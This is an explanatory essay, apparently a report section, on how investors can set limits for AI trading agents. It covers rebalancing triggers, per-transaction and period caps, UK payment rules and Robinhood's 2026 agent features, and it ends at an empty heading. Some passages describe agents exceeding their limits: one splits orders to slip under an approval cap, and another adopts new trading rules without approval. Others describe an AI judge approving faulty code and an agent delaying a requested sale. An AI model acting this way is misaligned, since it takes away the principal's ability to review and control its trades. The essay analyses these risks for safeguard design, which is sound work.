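With evidence this mixed, the investor should choose 35% because it is the most technology she can bear to hold, and shouldn't expect the number to raise her returns. Her rule also only sells technology, while the studies tested rules that also buy, and part of the gain they report comes from buying after a fall. To match them, her rule would have to buy technology once a drop of about 22% had taken it down to 25% of the portfolio.

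Predictable rebalancing rules cost investors money in a way that brokerage statements don't show. Harvey and colleagues found that when stocks have outgrown their targets and large funds are due to sell, stock returns over the next day are about 0.17 percentage points lower. They estimate that this costs investors around $16 billion a year, and that other traders can profit by selling first. Randomising the dates would remove most of the cost. The investor's $8,400 is far too small to matter, but thousands of agents with the same trigger could recreate the problem.

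Parker (2026), in *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"*, accepts that the price effect is real but considers it small next to the cost of holding a fixed target. If shares rise because companies will earn permanently more, they become a larger part of everyone's wealth, and an investor has reason to hold more of them. Parker would therefore let the target vary with market conditions. This is a strong argument against leaving a 30% technology target untouched for a decade, but a weaker one against a permission that lapses after twelve months and exists to limit her dependence on one sector, whatever its prospects.

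None of this settles which technology shares to sell. In *Smart Rebalancing*, Arnott, Li and Linnainmaa (2024) studied a similar choice, using data from 1963 to 2020 on portfolios that pick stocks by traits such as cheapness or recent price gains. They limited how much each portfolio could trade and compared ways of choosing trades within that limit. Making the trades with the strongest signals first usually beat trading everything in proportion, and it worked even better with a threshold trigger than with a calendar, according to Arnott's summary for CFA Institute, *Implementation Shortfalls Hamstring Factor Strategies* (2024). A household has no such signal to rank its shares by, but it can still fix an order in advance, such as selling the largest holding first, which would also reduce its dependence on a single company.

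### What "too big" leaves open

Most people would probably tell the agent to "rebalance when tech gets too big" rather than state a target, a trigger and a stopping point. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models design trading strategies, grades instructions by how much they leave out. The easiest contain every number, harder ones omit one or more, and the hardest give only a skeleton with ambiguous descriptions, such as "too big". Filling in 35% and 30% helps, but two careful people could still apply the rule differently to the same portfolio.

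They might disagree first about which companies count as technology. The industry classification behind the S&P 500's sectors puts Alphabet and Meta under communication services and Amazon under consumer discretionary. If the investor's $42,000 includes $9,000 in those three companies, a strict reader would count only $33,000, or 29.5% of the portfolio. Another reader might also count the technology stocks held by her funds. If she keeps $40,000 of her other money in a broad index fund, and technology makes up 30% of that fund, her exposure rises to $54,000, or 48.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but only the second would trigger a sale.

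Which accounts the rule covers can matter as much. An agent connected to Robinhood can read all of a customer's accounts but trade in only one of them. Suppose the account it can trade in holds $60,000, including $15,000 in technology, and the investor's other accounts hold the remaining $52,000, including $27,000 in technology. Technology is then 25% of the agent's account but 37.5% of all the accounts together. If she wants the rule to cover everything, the agent has to make the whole $8,400 sale in the one account, leaving it with just 11% in technology.

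Whether a rule triggers action also depends on which price it uses. Technology might touch 35.2% at noon and close at 34.6%, so a rule that uses live prices would trigger a sale and one that uses closing prices wouldn't. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy a stock after each 2% daily fall has the same problem, because the fall could be measured from the previous close or from that day's high. It's also unclear whether the agent would buy once or three times if the stock dropped 6% in a day.

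"Rebalance" also doesn't specify what to buy. Moving money into cash, bonds or a fund of smaller companies would reduce her technology share, but these options carry very different risks.

If she holds the shares in a taxable account and paid $30,000 for shares now worth $42,000, selling $8,400 of them produces a taxable gain of $2,400, and selling $2,800 produces one of $800. Zhang and colleagues expect that investors who pay tax should rebalance no more often than their results suggest, and perhaps less often. They also recommend rebalancing with new money where possible. If she put an $8,000 bonus into her other holdings, technology would fall to 35% of her portfolio without a taxable sale.

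A version that two people would apply alike has to answer all of these questions:

> 1. Check once each trading day, after the close, using official closing prices.
> 2. Add up all holdings and cash in my brokerage account and my retirement account.
> 3. Count as technology every company on the list I approved on 4 January, plus the technology portion of each fund as its manager last published it.
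> 4. If technology exceeds 35.00% of the total, sell technology shares in my brokerage account at 11 a.m. on the next trading day, at the market price. Use the closing prices from the check to work out how many shares to sell to bring technology down to 30% of the total, and round down to whole shares.
> 5. Start with the largest holding, and within it sell the shares that cost me the most.
> 6. Put the proceeds into the short-term government bond fund I have named.
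> 7. If a price is missing, the account holds too few shares, or the sale would take my taxable gains this year above $3,000, ask me instead of trading.
> 8. After a sale, wait 20 trading days before selling again.

Two people with the same account statements and the same prices should now arrive at the same order. In the original example, where the brokerage account holds all $42,000 in individual shares, the rule leads to a sale of just under $8,400 and a gain within the tax limit. A second sale that year would probably require the investor's approval.

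But with a precise rule, both people would make the same mistakes. If a large chipmaker goes public in June and she buys its shares, the list from January won't include it. The 20-day wait prevents a flurry of small sales, but it also stops the agent from selling again if technology shares surge in the second week.

### When a language model helps

Once the rule is in this form, an ordinary program can run it without a language model. The program only has to multiply, divide and compare, and it will return the same answer from the same inputs every time. A language model's output can vary between runs, and the model itself can change while the permission lasts, which *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) lists among the ways AI agents differ from the trading algorithms firms already know how to oversee.

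*LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that, in AI agents generally, ordinary code should control the sequence of steps and call the model only for a step that needs judgement. Compliance with the rules then no longer depends on the model following them.

Two experimental trading systems work much like this. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe an agent that has traded on a simulated account at live market prices since August 2026. Its strategies are readable files with conditions such as "price < 170". Plain code checks these conditions every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, without a model, and once a trigger fires, it stays off until the operator resets it. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) presents a system in which language models read the news and propose target holdings, while fixed code turns the targets into orders. An emergency check runs every 30 minutes,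 also without a model. Calls to the models sometimes fail, so the system retries up to seven times and then switches to another company's model. That may be acceptable for reading the news, but there is little reason to rely on such calls to check whether 37.5 is greater than 35.

Fixed code can also fail without anyone noticing. Zhang and Li report that all four of AllPath's live strategies were once left in draft for days, so none of their stop-losses were active, while every screen displayed them normally. Such a failure is especially easy to miss with a rule that rarely triggers, because an investor who hears nothing can't tell whether technology is at 33% or the rule was never switched on. A daily message with the latest percentage would let the investor tell the difference.

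Many investors can't write the program themselves and will want a language model to do it. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) tested how well this works. They built 800 trading strategies as working programs, had a language model restate each one as a trader's casual message, and asked other models to turn the messages back into code. They then ran each original and its copy on the same bitcoin prices and compared the trades.

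Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, reproduced the strategy exactly in 57.5% of the 200 tasks it attempted. In another 27.5%, its code ran without errors but took the wrong position more than a tenth of the time that either its program or the original was in the market or about to enter it. Weaker models did far worse, even though they usually understood the request. Given a menu of possible components, three of the four identified the strategy with about 94% accuracy, but 79% of the programs based on a fully correct reading still traded differently from the original. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) also found that models struggle more with implementing trading logic than with programming syntax.

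The investor's rule should be much easier to program. Code for the MintEval strategies has to track details such as a moving stop-loss over thousands of price updates, while code for her rule only has to track whether an order is pending and when the last sale took place. Some of the mismatches may also come from ambiguous messages rather than the models. None of these studies measured the error rate for a plain percentage trigger.

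Having a second model read the code is a poor way to find such errors. Wang and colleagues gave the code to an AI judge, which approved all 55 of Opus's silent failures. The judge did reject all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong strategy, so it could tell when a program followed a different strategy, but it missed errors in programs meant to follow the right one. Running the program on cases with known answers is more reliable. The investor could check that it does nothing at 34% or at exactly 35%, sells $8,400 at 37.5%, and does nothing while that sale is pending.

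A language model is more useful before the rule exists. Given an instruction such as "rebalance when tech gets too big", it can prompt the investor to specify which companies and accounts she means, show her how her answers change the result, and draft the eight clauses for her approval. Later it can read company filings and suggest additions to the January list, or explain a sale in plain English. In each case she can check the work before it affects a trade.

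The case for letting a model adjust the trades is less certain. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, suggests that language models could improve on threshold and calendar rules by timing trades around events, estimating costs and taking tax into account, but notes that researchers have rarely tested risk controls of this kind separately from the rest of a system. Conventional software already does some of this work, such as choosing the shares with the smallest taxable gain, which only requires sorting. Timing trades around events requires reading and judgement, but it also gives the agent a reason to delay a sale the investor asked for.

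In AllPath, a language model reviewed the day's trading each night and proposed changes to the strategies. For five weeks the system automatically applied any change that passed a set of mechanical checks, and all 56 passed. The operator eventually deleted 11 of the 19 new rules that the agent introduced without approval, typically about eight days after they took effect. These deletions reflect one person's opinion of one agent on a simulated account, so they don't establish that the rules were bad, but they do suggest that the investor should let her agent propose new triggers and keep the decision to adopt them for herself.

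## Amount limits: which transactions need no further approval

Unlike the investor's rule, which depends on an event, the retirement saver's permission depends mainly on the size of each transaction. A size limit takes one line of code to check, but people can easily mistake it for a limit on how much the agent can do in total.

### Six kinds of limit

A principal can combine a per-transaction cap, like the saver's $1,000, with five other limits, and each of the six leaves a different gap.

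| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | Less than $1,000 a trade | The size of one trade | How many trades the agent makes |
| Period cap | At most $5,000 a month | The total traded in a month | What the agent buys |
| Count limit | At most ten trades a month | The number of trades, and any fixed fee on each | The size of each trade |
| Position limit | No more than 10% of the plan in one fund | Dependence on one holding | How often the agent trades in and out of it |
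| Loss limit | No new trades once the account has lost $2,000 | Losses from further trades | Losses on what the account already holds |
| Dedicated account | $5,000 in a separate account | All the money the agent can lose, if it can't borrow | Everything that happens inside the account |

Suppose c is the per-transaction cap, n the count limit and C the period cap. The most the agent can transact in a period is the smaller of n × c and C. With a $1,000 cap per trade, ten trades a month and a $5,000 monthly cap, the maximum is $5,000, because ten trades of $1,000 would exceed the monthly cap. If the principal allows only four trades, the maximum falls to $4,000 and the monthly cap has no effect. If she sets neither a count limit nor a period cap, the total the agent can transact is unlimited.

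The authorisation also needs to define the period the cap covers. A cap of $5,000 per calendar month lets the agent trade $5,000 on 31 January and another $5,000 on 1 February. A rolling cap prevents this by adding up the previous 30 days' trades before each new one.

Position and loss limits depend on market prices as well as on the agent's trades. A fund can grow past 10% of the plan without the agent buying more of it, so the principal has to decide whether the limit only blocks new purchases or also requires a sale. A limit that requires a sale becomes a trigger condition, much like the 35% rule. A loss limit takes effect only after the loss, and if prices drop overnight, the account may lose well over $2,000 before the agent can stop. It can also halt an agent that has done nothing wrong if the whole market falls.

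A dedicated account is the easiest of the six to understand. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes the equivalent for payments, a pre-funded "AI wallet" from which an agent can spend without approval for each purchase. A dedicated account suits a person who wants to experiment with a few hundred dollars better than it suits the retirement saver, who wants help with his whole plan.

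### Turnover in a $200,000 plan

Suppose the saver's plan holds $200,000. If the per-transaction cap were his only limit, the agent could make 200 transactions of just under $1,000 each, together worth almost as much as the whole plan, without asking him about any of them.

His permission also caps total trading at $3,000 a month, or 1.5% of the starting balance. If he raised the cap to $5,000, or 2.5%, the agent would need at least 40 months to trade as much as the plan held at the start.

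These figures count a switch between funds once. A program that added the $900 sale to the $900 purchase would record $1,800 and use up the monthly cap twice as fast. If he pays in $800 a month and the agent's investment of that money counts towards the $3,000 cap, only $2,200 remains for switches. If a pay rise takes his contribution above $1,000, the agent will have to ask him every month about a routine purchase. He could avoid both problems with contributions by exempting those that the agent invests in a mix of funds he has already approved.

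Turnover measures how much money moves, not how much the saver loses. If each switch costs 0.1%, moving his $200,000 between two nearly identical index funds costs him $200, and he would notice no other effect. But if the agent moved it all into a single-industry fund that then fell by 40%, he would lose $80,000. And if every fund fell by 20%, he would lose $40,000 even if the agent made no trades.

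A turnover cap still roughly limits the losses from bad purchases. As long as the agent can't borrow or trade options, a $5,000 purchase can't lose more than $5,000. The cap doesn't protect against an agent that fails to act. If a fault left his contributions in cash for three years, turnover would be zero and no limit in the table would be breached.

### One sale or nine orders

Suppose the investor adds the saver's cap to her own rule, so that her agent needs approval for any sale of $1,000 or more. Technology then reaches 37.5% of her portfolio, and the rule requires a sale of $8,400. The agent would need her approval to sell that amount in a single order, but it could split the sale into nine orders of about $933 each and place them all without asking her.

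Traders have good reasons to split an order, such as to avoid pushing the price down, as with the 50,000 shares in a small company. If the investor's only worry was that an extra zero might turn a $900 order into a $9,000 one, nine small orders would be safe.

But all nine orders come from one decision, based on one reading of 37.5%, so if that reading is wrong, every order is wrong. Presumably she added the cap to see decisions of this size before they took effect, and splitting the order prevents that. An agent could split orders without intending to evade the cap, because it is trying to finish its task and small orders go through while large ones wait for approval.

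The cap should therefore apply to the decision, so all orders that follow from one reading should be added together. This is hard to check because, although a program can easily add up one day's sales, the agent could spread nine orders over nine days. A cap on the total for a period is more reliable because it applies however many orders the agent places.

*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests that regulators might assess an agent's payments in two stages, checking first what the user authorised and then whether each transaction fits those terms. In its example, the user gives the agent a budget of £100 a month, so splitting a payment would not let the agent spend more. If the terms only capped each transaction, the agent could split a large payment into any number of smaller ones that would each pass.

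A period cap can also be too small for the trigger it accompanies. Under the saver's cap of $3,000 a month, the investor's agent could send only three of the nine orders each month and would not finish until the third month. By then technology might have climbed to 45% of her portfolio or dropped to 25%. If she is willing to let the agent sell $8,400 without asking her, she should set the cap above that amount, say at $10,000 for each decision, and accept that larger sales will need her approval.

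A burst of small orders may also trigger fraud checks. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise an alert when several payment requests arrive in quick succession, because that pattern usually points to a compromised account. A similar check at her broker might block the fifth order and leave the sale less than half finished.

### Small transactions with large consequences

Even a cap that no one can get around works well only if larger transactions matter more, and in a retirement plan they often don't. An agent with a $1,000 cap would need approval to switch $50,000 between two funds that track almost the same index, even though the switch would change the portfolio very little and wouldn't normally create a tax bill inside a US retirement plan.

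Now suppose the agent withdraws $900. If the saver is 45, he will generally owe income tax and an additional 10% tax on the withdrawal, according to the US tax agency, the IRS. At an income tax rate of 22%, he would owe $288, nearly a third of the money. In a SIMPLE IRA, a type of plan for small employers, the additional tax is 25% during the first two years, so he would owe $423.

The additional tax applies only to the taxable part of a withdrawal, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 558, Additional tax on early distributions from retirement plans*. The agency also makes exceptions, including one withdrawal a year of up to $1,000 for a personal emergency, and money that the saver moves into another retirement plan within 60 days. He can use those 60 days to reverse a mistaken withdrawal, provided he reads the monthly list of transactions that his agent sends him.

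The investor faces a milder version of this problem in her taxable account. If she sells $900 of shares that cost her $100, she has a taxable gain of $800. If she sells $8,400 of shares that cost her $8,300, her gain is only $100. A $1,000 cap on each sale would require her approval for the second sale but not the first.

Some of the most serious changes involve no amount. In 1987 Jeffrey Rolison joined Procter & Gamble's retirement plan and named his girlfriend as the sole beneficiary. The couple separated in 1989, but he never changed the form, and when he died in 2015 the plan held $754,006.54. NAPA's *Court backs 401(k) beneficiary designation* reports that a federal court ruled the form was still valid. In June 2025 his estate was asking an appeals court to overturn decisions in her favour, according to Law360's *Procter & Gamble U.S. Business Services Co, et al v. Estate*. The case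 didn't involve AI, but an agent with access to the same form could redirect a whole plan without moving any money. The effect might take decades to appear, and a list of transactions wouldn't show the change.

Changes to contributions can also fall below a cap. Suppose the saver earns $60,000 a year and the agent cuts his contributions from 8% of pay to 3%. The plan then receives only $250 a month less, but after 20 years at a 5% return it would be roughly $100,000 smaller, and the gap would be wider if his employer had been matching his contributions. He would have received the $250 a month as pay, less tax, but he might well have spent it.

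The saver's permission doesn't cover withdrawals or changes to beneficiaries or contributions, so these need his approval whatever the amount. That restriction probably protects him more than the $1,000 cap does.

### How large a trade is worth checking

The saver also has to set an amount limit for the transactions he permits. A simple model can help him choose it, though all its figures are invented for illustration.

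Let s be the size of a trade, p the chance that it contains an error, and L the share of the trade that an error would cost him. Without a review, he can expect to lose p × L × s on average. If a review catches an error with probability q, it saves him q × p × L × s on average. If each review costs him a in time and trouble, it is worthwhile for any trade larger than

s* = a / (q p L)

Suppose a review takes $2 worth of his time and catches half of all errors, 2% of trades contain an error, and each error costs 10% of the trade's value. The break-even trade size is then s* = 2 / (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1) = $2,000. Reviewing a $1,000 trade would cost him $2 and save an average of $1, while reviewing an $8,400 trade would save an average of $8.40. On these figures, his cap is too low and he could double it.

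The answer depends heavily on how carefully he reads.

| Share of errors a review catches (q) | Size above which review is worthwhile (s*) |
|---|---|
| 80% | $1,250 |
| 50% | $2,000 |
| 25% | $4,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 |

A careless reviewer should review fewer trades, because a check that catches only one error in twenty isn't worth $2 on a $5,000 trade. An unreviewed $9,000 trade still has an expected loss of $18, however, so a saver who knows he skims his messages needs some other protection, such as a smaller period cap.

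A glance also costs less than a careful reading. If he spends only 20 cents' worth of time and catches 10% of errors, s* falls to $1,000. So s* depends on the cost of a review divided by the share of errors it catches.

That share may depend on the cap itself. With a cap of $200, the saver might receive fifty requests a month and approve them all without reading them. If a cap of $2,000 reduced that to five, he might read each one carefully. The model treats his attention as fixed, so it understates the case for a higher cap if frequent requests wear him down.

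The formula also gives different caps for different kinds of transaction. For a switch between two similar funds, an error might cost 1% of the trade, so s* is $20,000. For the early withdrawal, where tax takes 32%, s* is $625. When a change has no amount, he can compare the cost of a review with the whole loss from a mistake. With the same $2, 50% and 2%, a review is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than 2 / (0.5 × 0.02) = $200. Leaving a $200,000 plan to the wrong person would cost $200,000, so a change of beneficiary is worth reviewing.

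The model's weakest assumption is that errors affect one trade at a time. Reviewing a single $933 order saves 93 cents on average, so none of the investor's nine orders would justify a $2 review. If one misreading affects all nine, a single review of the group saves $8.40 on average. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions could get every trade wrong for months, and a per-transaction cap would not stop it.

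A period cap deals with that risk, and the saver can calculate it from the loss he is willing to accept. If he is willing to lose $500 before he sees his monthly list of transactions, and an error costs 10% of each trade, the cap should be $500 / 0.1 = $5,000.

### Caps in variable recurring payments

UK variable recurring payments already use both of the saver's caps. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the current standard from the body that sets technical rules for UK open banking, covers "sweeping", which means moving money automatically between a customer's own accounts. Every consent must state:

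- the name and account details of the payee
- a maximum for each payment
- a maximum for each day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year
- an expiry date, which can be "ongoing"

The payment provider must either let the customer choose these terms or fill them in itself and let the customer change them. The bank has to reject any payment outside these terms.

Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* gives example limits of £100 per payment and £1,000 per month, so ten full-sized payments use up the monthly allowance. *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a guide from the payments company Modulr, uses limits of £250 and £1,000, which allow four full-sized payments a month.

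The FAQs also cover several details that the saver's permission leaves open. If a customer sets a cap of £31 per calendar month on 15 October, the provider can take only £17 that month, because the cap is reduced in proportion to the days left. Payments that the bank rejects don't count towards the cap. Refunds don't restore it, so a customer who pays £400 and gets it all back has still used £400 of the month's allowance. That makes sense for a limit on how much money moves, but it could surprise someone who thinks the cap limits spending.

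One consent can include up to six period caps, one for each length of time. A customer could allow £1,000 a month and also £200 a day, which would reduce the amount a provider could take just before and after the end of a month. But under the standard, caps apply to each consent separately, so a customer who allows two providers £1,000 a month each has authorised £2,000 a month in total. Someone who uses several AI agents would face the same problem and would need a cap on the whole account.

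The list of required terms doesn't include a limit on the number of payments, so a provider could take £1,000 as a thousand payments of £1. This is a little surprising, because OBIE's *Variable Recurring Payments (VRPs)*, the proposal on which the standard builds, relied partly on such a limit. It argued that a customer explicitly consents to each payment if the consent fixes the payee, fixes or caps the number or frequency of payments, and clearly limits their value. A draft standard from Open Finance UAE does list a maximum number of payments per period.

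The proposal also warned that terms looser than the service needs would weaken the claim that the customer had consented to each payment. It rated payments as riskier when the money would be hard to recover, as with long-term savings accounts. A retirement plan is an extreme case, since the saver may have to pay tax to withdraw the money.

Much of the protection in these consents comes from the fixed payee. If an error or a thief triggers a sweeping payment, the money still goes to an account in the customer's own name. An agent that shops around for the best price can't name the payee in advance, so it lacks this protection and has to rely more on the caps. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* allows consents without a fixed payee for payments other than sweeping, but only if the bank and the provider have a contract that covers them.

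The saver's agent couldn't use the sweeping rules to invest either, because the order that requires the largest UK banks to support sweeping doesn't cover moving money into investments, even through a savings account that passes it on automatically. A newer scheme covers recurring payments to businesses and government. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that it launched on 2 June 2026 and that the customer again sets who can collect money, how much and for how long. Variable recurring payments already make up around 16% of UK open banking payments, according to an FCA figure cited in Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026).

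### Small payments that skip authentication

UK rules also let banks skip strong customer authentication for small payments. Banks normally have to do this check, which confirms who the customer is in two different ways, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. The customer still has to start each payment, so the exemption doesn't give an agent permission to spend.

The current online limits are in the FCA's *Chapter 3 Exemptions from strong customer authentication* (2021), and the euro figures come from the EU text in *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*.

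| Type of payment | Limit on one payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Online, UK | £25 | £85 in total, or five payments |
| Online, EU text | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| Contactless, UK, before 19 March 2026 | £100 | £300 in total, or five payments |
| Contactless, UK, since 19 March 2026 | None in the rules | None in the rules, but the bank must judge the payment low risk |

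These limits combine a per-transaction cap with a running total or a count, much like c, C and n, but the allowance resets when the customer authenticates instead of on the first of the month. The saver could apply the same rule, so that after $3,000 of trades without approval, his agent would have to stop until he had looked at the list and confirmed it. If he wasn't paying attention, the agent would stay idle after reaching the limit, whereas under a monthly cap it could resume trading the next month.

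Copying the online rule could let a program exceed its limit, because both running limits cover only previous payments. A customer who has spent exactly £85 since the last authentication can make one more payment of £25, bringing the total to £110. If the bank counts payments instead, a sixth payment can go through and the total can reach £150. To avoid this, the saver's program should include the proposed trade when it checks the total.

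The FCA removed the fixed contactless limits through its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). Banks can still consider the size of a payment, the running total, the number of recent payments and the customer's usual behaviour, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in Payment Services and Electronic Money Approach Document*. The trade body UK Finance says in *Contactless cards information* that most customers would see no immediate change. The FCA kept fixed limits for online purchases on the grounds that the risk is slightly higher when the customer isn't physically present, which is also the case when an agent makes the payment.

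Larger online payments can also skip authentication if the provider's fraud rate is at or below a reference rate, the payment is under the threshold for that rate, and a real-time check finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending. A provider whose fraud rate stays above the reference rate for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. A company that runs AI agents could set caps in the same way, by measuring errors across all its customers. In the review model, halving the error rate doubles the minimum size at which a trade is worth checking. A single saver would have too few trades to measure the error rate this way. If his agent makes three trades a month and 2% contain errors, the first error would take well over a year to appear, on average.

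Two other exemptions have no limit on amount and depend instead on where the money is going. Banks may skip authentication when the customer pays someone on a list of trusted payees, or moves money between their own accounts at the same bank. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that the trusted-payee exemption could suit some purchases by AI agents. A customer might approve a supermarket once and let the agent order groceries from it each week, but without a cap the agent could order far too many.

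The online figures may not last. The Treasury has committed to revoking the authentication requirements in the payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on modernising payment services regulation* (2026). In *Modernising payment services regulation*, HM Treasury also asks whether the rules on authentication and consent need to change for payments by AI agents. If the FCA treats online payments as it has treated contactless ones, banks will choose their own thresholds. One bank could then ask for a fingerprint at £25 and another at £250, even if their customers had given their agents the same permission.

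## What brokers and AI companies offer in 2026

In 2026 several brokers began letting AI agents trade for ordinary customers. Robinhood first let customers connect their own agents and then built agents into its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes Robinhood as the first broker to release a trading agent for non-technical users to so many customers. The investor with the technology rule could do much of what she wants there, but the retirement saver could not, because an agent's account can't be a retirement account.

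### Connecting an outside agent

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside AI agents such as Claude or ChatGPT. The customer connects the agent through MCP and opens a dedicated account for it, and the agent can trade only with the money in that account. The customer gets a push notification after each trade, can follow the agent's activity, profits and losses live in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At first agents could trade only stocks, as Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reported. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, according to the comparison site Finder, though agents can't place options orders that combine several contracts, or transfer, stake or lend crypto.

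In one of Robinhood's examples, a long-term investor's agent checks whether she holds too much in any sector and rebalances. In another, an agent builds a portfolio of AI or semiconductor companies, watches for new ones, and rebalances "toward the strongest opportunities at a regular cadence". The second example sets a schedule for trading but almost no rule for what to buy. Despite the regular schedule, it is less predictable than returning to 60% shares and 40% bonds every quarter, because the agent decides which opportunities are strongest.

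Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that an outside agent could use in June 2026. They let it read holdings, get prices for up to 20 companies at a time, simulate an order, place one, and cancel one that hasn't filled. None of the listed tools stores a rule. If an investor wants technology trimmed when it reaches 35% of her portfolio, her own agent has to store the rule, check it on time, calculate the percentage and send the sell order. The order Robinhood receives doesn't show whether technology had reached 35%.

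Simulating an order and placing one are separate tools, so the agent can place an order without simulating it first. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", which is vague. A customer can tell her agent to wait for approval, but must rely on the model to follow that instruction. Robinhood is adding its own approval setting for outside agents, but Finder reported in November that not all customers had it yet.

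### A credit card for the agent

Robinhood launched a virtual credit card for agents on the same day. The card is attached to the customer's Robinhood Gold Card, and the agent can use its number to pay online. Robinhood doesn't find the products, so the agent has to reach the checkout by itself and then fetch the card number.

Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes two settings. The customer can approve every purchase in the app before it goes through, or she can turn approval off, in which case she must accept a monthly limit. That is a good rule, because it caps her total spending when she no longer sees each purchase. Approval is opt-in, according to the launch statement, and she can change both settings later.

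The monthly limit is a period cap, and the card has no setting to cap each purchase. Robinhood suggests that a sneaker collector could tell an agent to buy a new release whenever the price drops below $300. With a monthly limit of $1,000, the agent could misread the price and pay $900 for a pair, or buy three pairs at $290 each, without exceeding the limit. The $300 condition exists only in the collector's instructions to the agent. Approving each purchase would catch both mistakes, but the sneakers might sell out before the collector saw the request.

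An agent with the card can read only that card's settings, number and transactions, while a trading agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. Deleting the virtual card ends the permission.

### Agents inside the app

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its own app. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account, chooses a model and describes a strategy in plain English. In a demonstration that Roberts watched, the models offered were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood's announcement described the agents as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers".

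Trade approvals are on by default for these agents, so a customer sees every trade before it happens unless she turns approvals off, which she can do at any time. The default matters because many customers will probably never change it. As Robinhood describes the setting, it can only be on or off, so a customer like the retirement saver can't choose to approve trades of $1,000 or more and let smaller ones through.

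Roberts reports that users can also limit how much an agent trades at a time, which sounds like a per-transaction cap. Robinhood's announcement mentions trading "within the strategy and limits you set", but its list of safety controls includes only the dedicated account and trade approvals, so it's unclear what happens to an order above the limit. Robinhood's software might block it or ask the customer, or the limit might be just another instruction to the model.

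Loops is the feature closest to a standing authorisation. Robinhood describes it as turning a strategy into a "standing, ongoing instruction". A customer could have the agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight "to look for opportunities while you sleep". The investor could write her 35% rule as a morning check almost word for word. The overnight search, however, leaves the agent to decide what counts as an opportunity while the customer can't object. Robinhood says she can turn a Loop off at any time. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed the feature as "coming soon".

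A trigger could also depend on data the customer pays for separately. Robinhood's Agent Apps, most of which cost $5 to $30 a month, supply information such as weather forecasts, stock trades by members of Congress, and social media trends. If a customer told an agent to sell when a stock goes viral, the sale would depend on how an outside company defines viral.

Checking a rule with a language model costs money even when no trade follows. Robinhood plans to offer GPT-6 Luna free until the end of 2026 and to charge for the other models by usage. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible, which may well be true of a single purchase. But if each check of a rule cost one cent, checking every minute of the regular trading day would cost almost $1,000 a year. Checking once every trading day, which is all the investor's rule needs, would cost about $2.50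 a year.

### The terms on automations

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, from July 2026, has the most detailed terms on standing instructions. Robinhood wrote it for employees who tested the in-app agent before release, so customers may have agreed to something different. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agent agreement for customers in early November, but Robinhood had updated its main customer agreement on 30 September, the day after it announced the agents. Under the July terms, the main agreement prevails if the two conflict.

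The July agreement calls standing instructions "automations", and Loops may be a later name for the same feature. An automation runs on a schedule or in response to market conditions, as often as every minute, and may place one or more trades each time. It could run 390 times in a regular US trading day, which lasts 390 minutes. If each run placed one order, a $1,000 cap per transaction would allow up to $390,000 of orders a day, provided the account had enough money.

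If trade approvals are off, an automation can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes it. The agreement doesn't provide for an expiry date, so a forgotten automation could still be trading years later.

The terms are less clear about an automation that runs while approvals are on. Under one passage, trades go through without review when approvals are off, which implies that the agent would otherwise have to ask. But the tester accepts in the closing acknowledgement that the agent can trade without confirmation "when you turn Trade Approvals off or create automations", so creating an automation might be enough. The instructions for stopping are also inconsistent. In one place, turning approvals on is enough to prevent new orders, but in another the tester must also pause or delete every automation, so doing both is safer.

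Pausing an automation stops the agent from sending new orders but doesn't cancel any that Robinhood has already received. Suppose the investor's agent sends an order at 11 a.m. to sell $8,400 of technology shares at slightly above the current price. She sees a notification at 11:05 and pauses the automation. If the price reaches that level at 3 p.m., the shares will still sell. To prevent this, she has to cancel the order itself before it fills, and Robinhood has no obligation to do it for her. A market order would usually fill within seconds, so she would probably be too late to cancel it. Robinhood's product page warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", which qualifies the promise of a one-tap disconnect.

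Other terms affect what the customer finds out:

- By turning on automated trading, she accepts that she may not see prices, disclosures or confirmations that she would normally see when placing a trade, even if the law requires Robinhood to show them.
- Robinhood treats a notice as received when it sends it, whether or not she opens it.
- A complaint typed into the agent's chat doesn't count as a complaint. She has to use Robinhood's support channels.
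- The agent remembers her holdings and past conversations, and this memory influences what it does later. She can ask to see the memory and correct it.

When an agent remembers earlier conversations, a customer's remark in March that she is "feeling good about chipmakers" could affect which shares it chooses to sell in June under a rule meant to last a year.

The July terms also allow the agent's account to be a margin account, in which the customer trades partly with money borrowed from the broker and can lose more than she put in. An investor who wants to limit her loss to $5,000 should open an account without margin.

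### Who bears the loss

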